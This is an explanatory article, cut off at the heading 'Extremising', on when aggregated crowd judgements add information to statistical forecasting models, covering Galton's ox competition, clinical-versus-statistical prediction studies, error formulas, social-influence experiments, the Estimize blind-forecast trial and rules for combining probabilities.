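# Crowd forecasts and hard data: when collective judgement adds information that statistical models miss

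## What is a crowd forecast, and what is it compared with?

A crowd forecast combines the judgements of many people into one forecast. The method may be a plain average, a formula that gives some people more weight than others, or a betting market, where people's trades set the price. Economists, epidemiologists, election analysts and bookmakers all use such forecasts, and most of them also have statistical models based on recorded data. Researchers have compared crowds with single experts and with these models. Anyone who already has a decent model needs to know whether adding the crowd's judgement improves a forecast that already uses the recorded data.

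### Galton's ox

Accounts of crowd forecasting usually start with a weight-judging competition at a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card and wrote on it what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing; the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards afterwards. In *Vox Populi*, Galton (1907) discarded 13 of the about 800 cards issued as defective or illegible and ranked the other 787. He took the median, or middle guess, as the voice of the people, reasoning that a majority would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He published a median of 1,207 lb and a weight for the ox of 1,198 lb, an error of less than one per cent.

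Both figures were slightly wrong. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) checked them against Galton's working papers at University College London. The median of the 787 guesses was 1,208 lb, and the organiser's letter gave the ox's weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1,197 lb. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median and the right gap of 11 lb, but miscopied the weight as 1,198 lb. Before publication, Galton seems to have tried to fix the resulting inconsistency by changing the wrong number. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) still repeats the published figures of 1,207 and 1,198 lb.

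The correction makes the crowd look more accurate if we use the mean guess as its forecast. After a reader tried to work out the mean from Galton's summary table, Galton (1907) replied in *Ballot Box* that it was actually 1,197 lb. This is exactly the ox's weight, though Galton seems never to have noticed. The exact match was partly luck, because the guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. The mean of 787 guesses this widely scattered would typically be off by a couple of pounds, even if the crowd had no shared bias.

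Half the entrants guessed between 1,162 and 1,236 lb, so the other half were at least 35 lb out. Galton's table suggests that only about one entrant in ten came closer than the median did. Part of this is arithmetic, because a median beats or ties at least half of its own crowd regardless of what the crowd knows. If the truth lies above the median, every guess below the median is further from the truth, and the reverse holds if the truth lies below it. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) makes this point and proposes a stricter standard, which is to compare the crowd with the winner of the contest. Exactly one person in Plymouth guessed 1,197 lb. The mean tied with that person, but the median lost. This standard is harsh, since nobody knew beforehand who the winner would be.

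Galton and a correspondent from Cornwall also disagreed about whether this was a crowd of ordinary people. Galton had compared the average entrant to the average voter. The correspondent objected that most people who enter such competitions are butchers, farmers and cattle dealers who judge weights for a living, and that Galton had therefore measured the judgement of experts. Galton replied that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts and that the worst guesses were too inaccurate, but he admitted that he had no facts to settle the question and suggested that future cards ask for the entrant's occupation. The same uncertainty applies to many modern crowds, because nobody has counted how many of their members are amateurs and how many are professionals.

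### Where crowd signals come from

A crowd signal is any number that reflects many people's judgement and that an analyst can use in a forecast. Some signals come from asking people directly, as the Plymouth organisers did. Consumer surveys do this, and so do prediction polls, which are platforms where people state probabilities and a formula combines them.

Markets produce another kind of crowd forecast. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and trades at 63 cents, the price can be read as a probability of about 63 per cent. Bookmakers' odds convert similarly. Odds that return 2.50 for every 1 staked correspond to a probability of 1/2.50, or 40 per cent, before removing the bookmaker's margin. Participants don't have to state a probability, and those who stake more move the price more.

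People also publish opinions for reasons that have little to do with forecasting. On Transfermarkt, a German football website, members debate what each player would be worth on the transfer market, and the site publishes a value. An analyst can add up the player values in each squad and use the totals to predict match results.

All of these signals draw on recorded facts, often heavily, as well as on opinion. Bettors have read the league table, fans raise their estimate of a player's value after he scores, and some traders run their own statistical models. So a good crowd forecast may owe most of its quality to information that a model already has.

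### Hard data, and how to score a forecast

Hard data are the recorded facts that a statistical model uses, such as a team's past match results, the gross domestic product figures that a national statistics office publishes, or the daily count of confirmed cases in an epidemic. Hard data can still contain errors. Statistics offices revise their estimates of output, and case counts miss people who never take a test. Survey answers about confidence, expectations and business conditions, which economists call soft data, belong among the crowd signals.

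The standard score for forecasts of a quantity is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. If a forecaster misses inflation by 1, 1 and 5 percentage points, the squared errors are 1, 1 and 25, their average is 9, and the RMSE is 3 points. This is higher than the plain average miss of 2.3 points because squaring gives the large error more weight.

The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose someone gives 80 per cent to an event that happens and 30 per cent to one that does not. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the average of the squares is a Brier score of 0.065. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50 per cent to everything scores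 0.25. Some researchers add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so it is necessary to check which formula each study used before comparing their results.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of, say, 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. If only five of ten such events happen, the forecaster looks overconfident, though ten cases are too few to be sure. Good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which days will be wet.

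### Why the statistical model is a serious rival

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared the accuracy of professionals and formulas. Both used a file on a person to predict an outcome such as success at college or a return to crime. Meehl found about 20 studies. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did as well as the professional or better in every one. In one early study, college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades from test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. An equation that used only one aptitude score and the student's high-school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

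Even a crude formula can predict better than human judges. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared ways of predicting how professors would later rate graduate students at the University of Oregon. The admissions committee's average rating correlated 0.19 with the later ratings. A regression on test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38, and adding up the same three measures with equal weights reached 0.48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The comparison is still relevant here because the committee's rating was itself an average over several judges, which makes it a very small crowd forecast.

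Dawes's explanation was that people are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining what they see. He cited a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw, and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

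The largest count comes from a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, which covered 617 comparisons from 136 studies of health and human behaviour. They counted a study as favouring one side only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, such as 60 per cent correct against 50. In the preliminary tally that Grove and Meehl reported, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were close to a tie and 8 favoured the professional. Grove and four co-authors published the full analysis in 2000. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives its results as 46 per cent for the formula, 48 per cent close to a tie and just under 6 per cent for the professional, or about 63, 65 and 8 studies. In most of the studies, the professional had all the information the formula used, and more. A second meta-analysis, from 2006, covered 48 predictions, of which 52 per cent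 favoured the statistical method and 10 per cent the professional.

Recht argues that the result follows almost by definition from the way researchers score forecasts. A forecaster who sees only the file has to give the same probability to everyone whose files are identical. The probability that earns the best average Brier score across that group is the share of the group for whom the event happened. A formula fitted to past cases estimates that share directly, and a professional working from the same file can at best match it. The argument holds only if there is a short list of possible outcomes, a machine can read the facts, and the future resembles the past.

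It also needs the file to be complete. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, so the table of past behaviour gives 90 per cent for this Friday. But the professor has just broken a leg, and anyone who knows that will predict better than the table. Meehl accepted that people notice such things and argued that one should still count how often they are right to depart from the table. In the studies he collected, these departures did not improve predictions on average.

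The evidence from medicine is less one-sided. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of prognosis and found 124 comparisons of how well doctors and models separate patients who will do badly from those who will not. Models did better in 25 per cent, doctors did better in 28 per cent, and 47 per cent showed no significant difference. In the four studies that compared calibration, the models did better. Because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias, this is weak support for the doctors, but it is a reason not to apply the older count to every field. For diagnosis, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found that rules and doctors missed similar proportions of cases in 36 of 46 comparisons.

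Nearly all of this evidence concerns professionals judging alone or in small committees. Averaging the judgements of a large crowd reduces the noise in individual judgements, an advantage those professionals lack. Whether this makes the crowd as accurate as a formula is an open question in each field, and the record since 1954 is a good reason not to assume that it does.

### More accurate than the model, or useful to it?

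People often confuse the claim that a crowd is more accurate than a model with the claim that adding the crowd's forecast improves the model. A crowd can easily be no more accurate than the model and still improve the model's forecasts when added to it.

Suppose a model misses the total number of goals in four matches by +2, −2, +2 and −2, and a crowd misses the same totals by +3, +3, −3 and −3. The crowd is less accurate, with an RMSE of 3 against the model's 2. But averaging the two forecasts for each match gives errors of +2.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −2.5, which lowers the RMSE to 1.8. The crowd's forecasts improve on the model's because the two sets of errors are uncorrelated and partly cancel.

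Something similar happens in emergency rooms, with single doctors in place of a crowd. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied patients with acute bleeding in the gut, for whom hospitals have a standard risk score built from nine recorded items. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors' own decisions to admit or discharge. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) used data on 2,893 of these patients to compare people with the same score. At most values of the score, the doctors' decisions still helped to predict who came to harm. Doctors can see and question the patient, and a hospital that relied on the score alone because it was more accurate would lose the information they add.

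If a crowd has a lower mean squared error than a model on the same set of cases, it always adds something to the model, because averaging the two forecasts gives a lower error than the model alone. This follows because the square of the average of two errors is never larger than the average of their squares. The combined forecast may still be less accurate than the crowd alone. For example, if the model is 4 too high and the crowd is 2 too high, their average is 3 too high.

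With cruder scores, a crowd can be more accurate than a model and still add nothing when the two are averaged. For example, a score might count only how often each forecast names the right winner of a match. If the crowd always favours the right winner but gives it only a 55 per cent chance, while the model is sometimes wrong but always gives its pick a very high probability, a plain average will favour the model's pick in every match. A fair test needs the accuracy of the model, the crowd and the combination on the same cases, but many published comparisons report only the first two.

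## When does averaging judgements reduce error?

Averaging reduces error because people make different errors, so one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. It does not reduce an error that everyone makes. The remaining error depends on the judges' shared bias, the size of their individual noise, and how strongly that noise is correlated between judges.

### Bias, noise and correlation

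Suppose n judges estimate the same quantity. Each judge's error is the sum of a bias b, which all the judges share, and a noise term, which averages zero over many questions and has variance s². The noise terms of any two judges have correlation r. If r is 0, you can't predict one judge's noise from another's, and if r is 1, all the judges make the same error.

The error of the average guess is b plus the average of the n noise terms. Because the noise is zero on average, the expected squared error is b² plus the variance of that average. To find the variance, add up the n individual variances (s² each) and the n(n − 1) covariances between different judges (rs² each), then divide the total by n². This gives:

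expected squared error = b² + s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

If 100 judges each have s = 10 and their noise is independent, the second term is 1 and the noise left in the average is 1.0, a tenth of a single judge's. If r is 0.3 instead, the second term is 30.7 and the noise left is about 5.5, only slightly less than in the average of three independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the second term cannot fall below rs², which is 30 here. A shared bias of 4 remains 4 however many judges there are.

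On a single question, correlated noise can't be distinguished from bias. If 100 people have read the same misleading article, their forecasts tend to miss in the same direction. The two can be told apart only over many questions, because the direction of correlated noise changes from question to question while bias stays the same. An analyst with a long record of the crowd's forecasts can therefore estimate the bias and subtract it, but can't do the same for the correlated noise.

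The spread of the guesses does not reveal the problem either. In the example with r = 0.3, the shared noise moves all the guesses together, so it does not add to their scatter around their own average, which has a standard deviation of about 8.4. Someone who assumed the guesses were independent would divide this by the square root of 100 and expect the noise in the average to be about 0.8, when it is about 5.5.

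The same caution applies to Galton's ox, because the estimate that the mean of 787 guesses would typically miss by a couple of pounds assumes independent errors. A correlation of only 0.1 between errors would raise the typical miss to roughly 20 lb. The mean matched the ox's weight exactly, but a single result is weak evidence that the correlation was below 0.1.

### The diversity prediction theorem

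The formula above describes what to expect over many questions. A related result holds exactly for any one set of guesses. Scott Page, who popularised it in his 2007 book *The Difference*, called it the diversity prediction theorem:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose three people guess 80, 100 and 150, and the truth is 120. Their errors are −40, −20 and +30, and the average squared error is 966.7. The mean guess is 110, so the guesses lie −30, −10 and +40 from the mean, and their variance is 866.7. The average squared error minus the variance is 100, which is the square of the crowd's error of −10.

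The proof uses the fact that each person's error equals the crowd's error plus that person's distance from the mean guess. When you square both sides and average over people, the cross terms cancel because the distances from the mean add up to zero.

Since a variance is never negative, the crowd's squared error can never exceed the average individual squared error. Reia and Fontanari (2020) explain in *Wisdom of crowds* that a more diverse crowd isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody can change the variance of the guesses while holding the individual errors fixed. If the person who guessed 80 says 20 instead, the variance more than triples to 2,866.7, but the average individual squared error rises by even more, and the crowd's squared error goes from 100 to 900. If that person says 110 instead, the variance falls to 466.7 and the crowd is exactly right. Reia and Fontanari also found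 that wider disagreement among professional forecasters of American output went with larger crowd errors.

The theorem is an identity, so it holds for good and bad crowds alike. It can help explain, after the event, why one crowd did better than another, because it separates the members' accuracy from the spread of their guesses.

A crowd's squared error can be lower than the average squared error of its members even when most of them are more accurate than the crowd. If nine people guess 121, one guesses 220 and the truth is 120, the mean guess is 130.9, which is further from the truth than nine of the ten guesses.

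### Bracketing

Two guesses bracket the truth when one is too high and the other too low. The term comes from Larrick and Soll's (2006) *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, a paper about why people underrate averaging. If the truth is 120, guesses of 100 and 150 bracket it. They miss by 20 and 30, or 25 on average, but their mean, 125, misses by only 5. Guesses of 80 and 100 do not bracket the truth. They miss by 40 and 20, or 30 on average, and their mean, 90, also misses by 30.

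Measured by absolute error, averaging two guesses beats the typical judge if the two guesses bracket the truth and ties with the typical judge if they don't. Measured by squared error, averaging helps even without bracketing, because squaring gives the worse guess more weight. In the second example, the individual squared errors average 1,000, while the mean guess has a squared error of 900.

Bias and correlation both make two judges less likely to bracket the truth. If the judges have independent, bell-shaped noise and no bias, they bracket it half the time. With s = 10, a shared bias of 4 lowers this to 45 per cent, a bias of 10 to 27 per cent and a bias of 20 to about 4 per cent. A correlation of 0.3 without any bias lowers it to 40 per cent.

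### Majority votes

For yes-or-no questions, the counterpart of averaging is a majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem on such votes in 1785. Suppose each voter is right with the same probability p, and the voters err independently. If p is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 per cent as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of 3 voters is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. If p is below one half, a majority is right less often than a single voter, and its chance of being right falls towards zero as the group grows. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time.

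Independence matters as much here as it does for averages. Suppose that on 80 per cent of questions the evidence is decent and each voter is right with probability 0.7, while on the other 20 per cent the evidence is misleading and each voter is right with probability 0.2. The average voter is still right 60 per cent of the time. But a very large jury will be right on nearly all the questions with decent evidence and wrong on nearly all the others, so its success rate levels off at about 80 per cent. Although the voters err independently within each question, they tend to be wrong on the same questions because they all rely on the same evidence.

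### What happens when people see each other's guesses?

People in real crowds rarely judge independently. Forecasters read each other's forecasts, and bettors can see the odds. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested a mild form of this influence on 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in 12 sessions of 12 people, and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers within 40 per cent of the truth, with more for closer ones. Between rounds, they saw no information about others' answers on two questions, the group's average on two, and everyone's individual answers on two. They could not talk, and they gained nothing by agreeing with each other.

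The first guesses show that the plain mean can be a poor summary of a crowd. Most were too low, but a few were enormous. The true number of murders was 198, and the mean guess was 838. Over all six questions, the mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21 per cent of cases. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so limits the effect of huge ones, was closer in 77 per cent, measured on the logarithmic scale. It was 174 for murders, but it was too low on all six questions, by between 12 and 55 per cent. The students shared a bias towards low numbers, which averaging more guesses on that scale would not have removed.

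When the students could see other people's guesses, their own guesses moved much closer together. The crowd's error hardly changed, and if anything fell slightly. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the small improvement to an accident of the design. They displayed the group's plain mean, which was usually far too high, and it pulled the crowd's guesses, which were too low, up towards the truth.

The word "undermine" in the title means that the crowd's estimate became less trustworthy to an outsider, not that it became worse. Lorenz and colleagues extended the idea of bracketing to 12 people by counting the guesses on whichever side of the truth has fewer. The best possible count is 6, and a count of 0 means the truth lies outside the range of guesses. Social influence lowered the count by about one compared with the control condition. It also made the students more confident, although as a group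 they were no more accurate. Anyone who took the narrow range of final guesses as a sign of reliability would have been misled.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a more favourable result by controlling whose answers each person could see. They placed 1,040 people in online groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Each person first answered independently, then had two chances to revise after seeing the average answer of their neighbours in the network. In 13 groups, everyone had four neighbours. In the other 13, one central person was the only neighbour of the remaining 39. A further 320 people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's.

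The table gives the errors before and after revision, in units of the standard deviation of the first guesses.

| Condition | Error of the group mean, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours each | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| One central person, whose guess lay towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| One central person, whose guess lay away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| No contact with others | 0.69 | 0.68 |

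In the groups without a dominant member, the mean guess became more accurate in 12 of 13 trials, even though the spread of the guesses fell by more than 40 per cent. Becker and colleagues explain this by the tendency of people with larger errors to revise more, even after allowing for how far they were from their neighbours. The more accurate people moved less, so their views had more weight in the final average. The correlation between error and revision was modest, at 0.25, and so was the gain, at about 11 per cent of the original error. An effect of this size would be easy to miss in an experiment as small as the one in Zurich.

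In the groups with a central person, the outcome depended on that person's first guess. Putting someone accurate in the centre would help, but accuracy on one kind of question hardly predicted accuracy on another, with correlations of about 0.04 for questions about counts and 0.03 for questions about percentages.

A dominant member isn't always harmful. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first guesses had a long tail of very high values, groups with more concentrated influence tended to reach more accurate means. When the guesses were closer to a symmetrical bell curve, groups with evenly spread influence did better. This is because a few absurd guesses can ruin a plain mean, and a central person picked at random is unlikely to have made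 one of them. The effect is real, but it arises partly from using the mean. An analyst who has the first guesses can deal with the tail by taking their median, without giving anybody extra influence.

### Better individuals, worse crowds

Studies in this literature disagree partly because they measure different things. Researchers who study advice usually ask whether individuals become more accurate, while those who study networks usually ask whether the group's average does. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, connect the two by applying the diversity prediction theorem before and after people communicate. The change in average individual squared error must equal the change in the crowd's squared error plus the change in the variance of individual estimates.

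Discussion can make individual guesses more accurate on average while making the crowd forecast worse. In the earlier example, the guesses were 80, 100 and 150 and the truth was 120. If the three people talk and revise their guesses to 95, 100 and 120, the mean drops from 110 to 105 and the crowd's squared error rises from 100 to 225. Yet the average individual squared error falls from 966.7 to 341.7, because the variance of the guesses falls by 750.

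Pilgrim and Becker checked this against 2,236 trials from six earlier papers and found that the variance fell in 90 per cent of the trials. When the group's average improved, people who revised their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse. In open discussions, and in numerical exchanges without a central person, this was true even when the group's average got worse. When the average got worse in groups with a central person, individual results were no better than chance. Even the most accurate quarter of participants tended to benefit.

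Group members who will each make a separate decision therefore usually benefit from talking to each other first. If someone outside the group wants a single number for a forecast, however, only the accuracy of the group's average matters, and the evidence on whether communication improves it is mixed.

### Does discussion help?

Most of these experiments let people exchange only numbers. A discussion also lets them exchange reasons, so someone who has made an arithmetic mistake or forgotten an obvious fact can find out. But talkative and persuasive people gain influence, whether or not they are right. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, Becker, Almaatouq and Horvat (2020) argue that open discussion can do better or worse than an exchange of numbers, depending on how the first guesses are distributed.

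Averaging the answers of many small discussion groups can reduce error. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), a paper mainly about AI models, summarises the research on people. Participants first answer questions alone, such as how many countries lie in the Southern Hemisphere, and then try to reach a consensus in small groups. In a 2018 study and several later ones, the average of the groups' answers was more accurate than the average of a large crowd of independent individuals. This is compatible with the error formula, because discussion raises the correlation within each group, but the groups deliberate separately, so their errors can still cancel. The method works only if discussion corrects enough individual errors to make up for the smaller number of separate answers. Most questions in these studies had answers that someone in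 the group might partly know or be able to work out, and it is less clear that forecasts of uncertain events would show the same gain.

Experimental evidence suggests that people can learn too little from each other as well as too much. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026), in *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, gave laboratory participants private clues about an unknown fact and let them guess repeatedly while watching their neighbours' guesses. Some networks could not have pooled all the clues even if everybody had behaved optimally, but participants also reacted too weakly to new information and did not imitate better-informed neighbours enough. Outcomes improved when the people in central positions had no private clue, presumably because they then passed on what they saw in their neighbours' guesses instead of defending their own opinion.

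### Hiding the consensus from earnings forecasters

Herding means giving weight to other people's estimates when making your own. The best field evidence on it comes from Estimize, a website that publishes the average of its users' forecasts of listed companies' quarterly earnings per share. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019) studied a sample of these users. About a third were financial analysts, and the others included students and people working in various industries. Until late 2015, users could look at the current average and everyone else's forecasts before entering their own. Da and Huang had records of the pages each user opened, so they could tell who had looked.

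Da and Huang first compared the two kinds of forecast for the same companies and quarters. Users who had looked were individually more accurate, but the average forecast of those who had not looked was closer to the truth in 59 per cent of 2,127 cases. Using the diversity prediction theorem, Da and Huang found that forecasts made after looking were also more alike, and that this loss of diversity outweighed the gain in individual accuracy.

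The error formula shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 people who see each other's forecasts have individual noise of 10 and a correlation of 0.3. As before, their average has noise of about 5.5. Hiding the forecasts might raise the individual noise to 12 and lower the correlation to 0.1. Each person's noise is then 20 per cent higher, but the noise in the average falls to about 4.0.

Forecasting in turn increases the error further, because earlier opinions get more weight in the average. Suppose three people forecast in turn, and the second and third each report a number halfway between their own opinion and the average so far. The first person's opinion then makes up 62.5 per cent of the final average, the second person's about 21 per cent and the third person's about 17 per cent. If their errors are independent, the final average is about as accurate as the average of 2.2 people instead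 of 3. This may be why the Estimize result differs from the one in Becker's networks, where everybody first answered independently and then revised at the same time.

People who choose not to look may differ from those who do, so Da and Huang ran an experiment with the site in 2015. For randomly chosen companies, randomly chosen users saw a page without the other users' forecasts. Da and Huang matched each of these blind forecasts with one that a different user had made within 24 hours on the normal page. Individually, the blind forecasts were slightly less accurate, by about 0.2 cents per share, but their average was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this count, but a simple sign test gives about 0.02, so the result is less certain than they report.

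A pilot with 13 companies also compared the blind forecasts with the same users' forecasts after the page became visible again. The blind average was more accurate for ten companies, less accurate for two and equally accurate for one. Most of the differences were tiny. For Apple, the blind average missed by 7.44 cents and the revised one by 7.45. Hiding the consensus did not reduce the total error, because the blind average reduced error by about 3.2 cents per share across the ten companies and increased it by the same amount across the two, mostly for Gilead Sciences.

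Estimize adopted blind forecasting for everyone in November 2015. For the same set of companies, its average forecast beat the Wall Street analysts' average 56.7 per cent of the time before the experiments and 64.1 per cent of the time after the switch. This supports the experimental findings, though other changes on the site or on Wall Street between the two periods could also explain the improvement. For companies with more than 30 forecasts, the improvement was smaller and could be due to chance.

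Blind users could still see the Wall Street forecast, so their forecasts were not fully independent. The users who looked at the page were acting reasonably. Da and Huang estimate that Estimize users on average gave their private information more weight than was best for their own accuracy. This overconfidence makes individual forecasts worse but brings more separate information into the average.

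### A bias that the whole crowd shares

Hiding other people's answers can't help if everybody makes the same mistake alone. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) studied this with American football fans, who bet more than $20,000 against point spreads over a season. A point spread is a handicap on the stronger team. If the spread is 7 points, a bet on the favourite pays only if the favourite wins by more than 7. The researchers set the spreads too high, which made the underdog the better bet.

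Favourites made up 89 per cent of the crowd's picks, though a wise crowd would have chosen mostly underdogs. The bias persisted among bettors who knew that the spreads were unfair to favourites, and it grew during the season. Simmons explains on Data Colada, a blog he writes with colleagues, that people begin by asking who will win the game, which is easier than asking who will beat the spread. The answer is usually the favourite, and people seldom abandon this first impression.

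This is the unfavourable case of Condorcet's theorem. When the typical fan is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority of fans is wrong even more often. More bettors would have made the crowd's judgement more consistent but not more accurate.

Changing the question did help. When Simmons and colleagues asked for the expected difference in points between the two teams, instead of a choice against the spread, the crowd's predictions were unbiased and more accurate. The fans evidently had useful knowledge about the teams that the betting question had kept them from using. Steyvers and Miller (2014) mention another remedy, training people to recognise common biases before they make their estimates, which works to some degree. Both remedies act on the judgements before they are combined, because a plain average can't remove a bias they all share. Formulas that give some judges more weight,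 or push a combined probability towards 0 or 100 per cent, can correct some errors that a plain average leaves.

### Noise, bias, both or neither

So far, every judge in the formula has had the same bias. If judges have different biases, b is the average of those biases, which may be close to zero. For example, supporters of two rival teams may each overrate their own side, but a crowd with equal numbers of both will have little bias overall. The biases cancel less fully when the mix is uneven. If 70 judges out of 100 are biased by +4 and 30 by −4, the average still has a bias of +1.6.

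The table shows the typical error (RMSE) of the average of 100 judges' estimates. Each judge has noise of 10 and a bias of 4, either up or down, so a single judge has a typical error of 10.8 in every row.

| Direction of the biases | Correlation of the noise | Typical error of the average | What averaging removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half up, half down | 0 | 1.0 | Bias and nearly all the noise |
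| All the same | 0 | 4.1 | Nearly all the noise, but no bias |
| Half up, half down | 0.3 | 5.5 | Bias and some of the noise |
| All the same | 0.3 | 6.8 | Some of the noise, but no bias |
| All the same | 1 | 10.8 | Neither |

In the last row, everybody copies one person or relies entirely on the same flawed source. The football bettors were closest to the second or fourth row, because they shared a bias that adding more bettors could not have removed. A large crowd may also be closer to the last row than it appears if most of its members have read the same few forecasts.

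As a crowd grows, its size soon stops being the main concern. If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3 and no overall bias, going from 100 judges to a million reduces the typical error only from 5.54 to 5.48. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.1 have a typical error of about 4.4, which is lower than a crowd of any size can reach with a correlation of 0.3.

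## How are many judgements combined into one forecast?

An aggregation rule turns many judgements into one forecast. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The rules in the table combine these into forecasts ranging from 0.67 to 0.93, because the rules rest on different assumptions about what the three people know and how they behave.

| Aggregation rule | Forecast | Main assumption |
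|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | Errors cancel on the probability scale |
| Median | 0.70 | Extreme judgements deserve little influence |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.71 | Errors cancel on the scale of log odds |
| The same, with the odds squared | 0.85 | Each person has some evidence the others lack |
| Product of the odds | 0.93 | All the evidence is separate, and everyone started from even odds |
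| Market price, cautious traders | 0.70 | People bet in proportion to how far the price is from their belief |
| Market price, traders indifferent to risk | 0.67 | People stake their whole budget on any advantage |

### Means and medians

The mean minimises the total squared distance from the individual judgements, and the median minimises the total absolute distance. If three people give probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean and median are both 0.70. If the third person says 0.99 instead, the mean rises to 0.76 and the median doesn't change. The median is the better choice if the third person was careless, but the worse one if that person had just heard decisive news.

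A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The analyst sorts the judgements, discards an equal share from each end and averages the rest. With three judgements, dropping the highest and the lowest leaves the median. Trimming helps when extreme judgements are mostly mistakes, but it discards useful information when the few people at one end know something the others don't.

Much of the evidence on combining probabilities comes from a single forecasting tournament, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. It posed geopolitical questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal by a given date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, nearly all of them graduates. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) combined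 the first thirty forecasts on a selection of the tournament's questions and found that the median generally did better than the mean.

Both rules can give inconsistent answers to linked questions. Dietrich and List imagine three experts who estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. Each expert's first two figures multiply to the third. But the three medians are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, and the first two multiply to only 2,756 billion. The means are inconsistent too. Anyone who needs all three numbers has to combine the judgements on two of them and calculate the third, and the forecast depends on which two they combine.

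### Averaging the odds

A mean also depends on the scale on which people answer. A natural alternative to probability is odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4. The product of these odds is 14, so their geometric mean is the cube root of 14, or 2.41. This corresponds to a probability of 2.41/3.41, or 0.71. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result.

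The choice between the two means hardly matters for forecasts near the middle of the scale, but it matters a lot for unlikely events. If one person says 1 per cent and another says 50 per cent, the plain mean is 25.5 per cent and the geometric mean of odds is 9 per cent. Moving from even odds to 1 per cent takes strong evidence, and averaging the odds gives that forecast a large influence to match. That influence is a mistake if people state extreme probabilities carelessly. With the geometric mean, a single forecast of 0 makes the combined forecast 0, unless the analyst first limits individual forecasts to a range such as 1 to 99 per cent.

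*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises another objection. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50 per cent to a different event and 25 per cent to each of the other two. By symmetry, each event should get a third. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5 per cent, so the total falls short of 100. The analyst can rescale the three numbers, but the forecast then depends on how the question groups the outcomes, which doesn't happen with a plain mean of the probabilities.

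### Extremising

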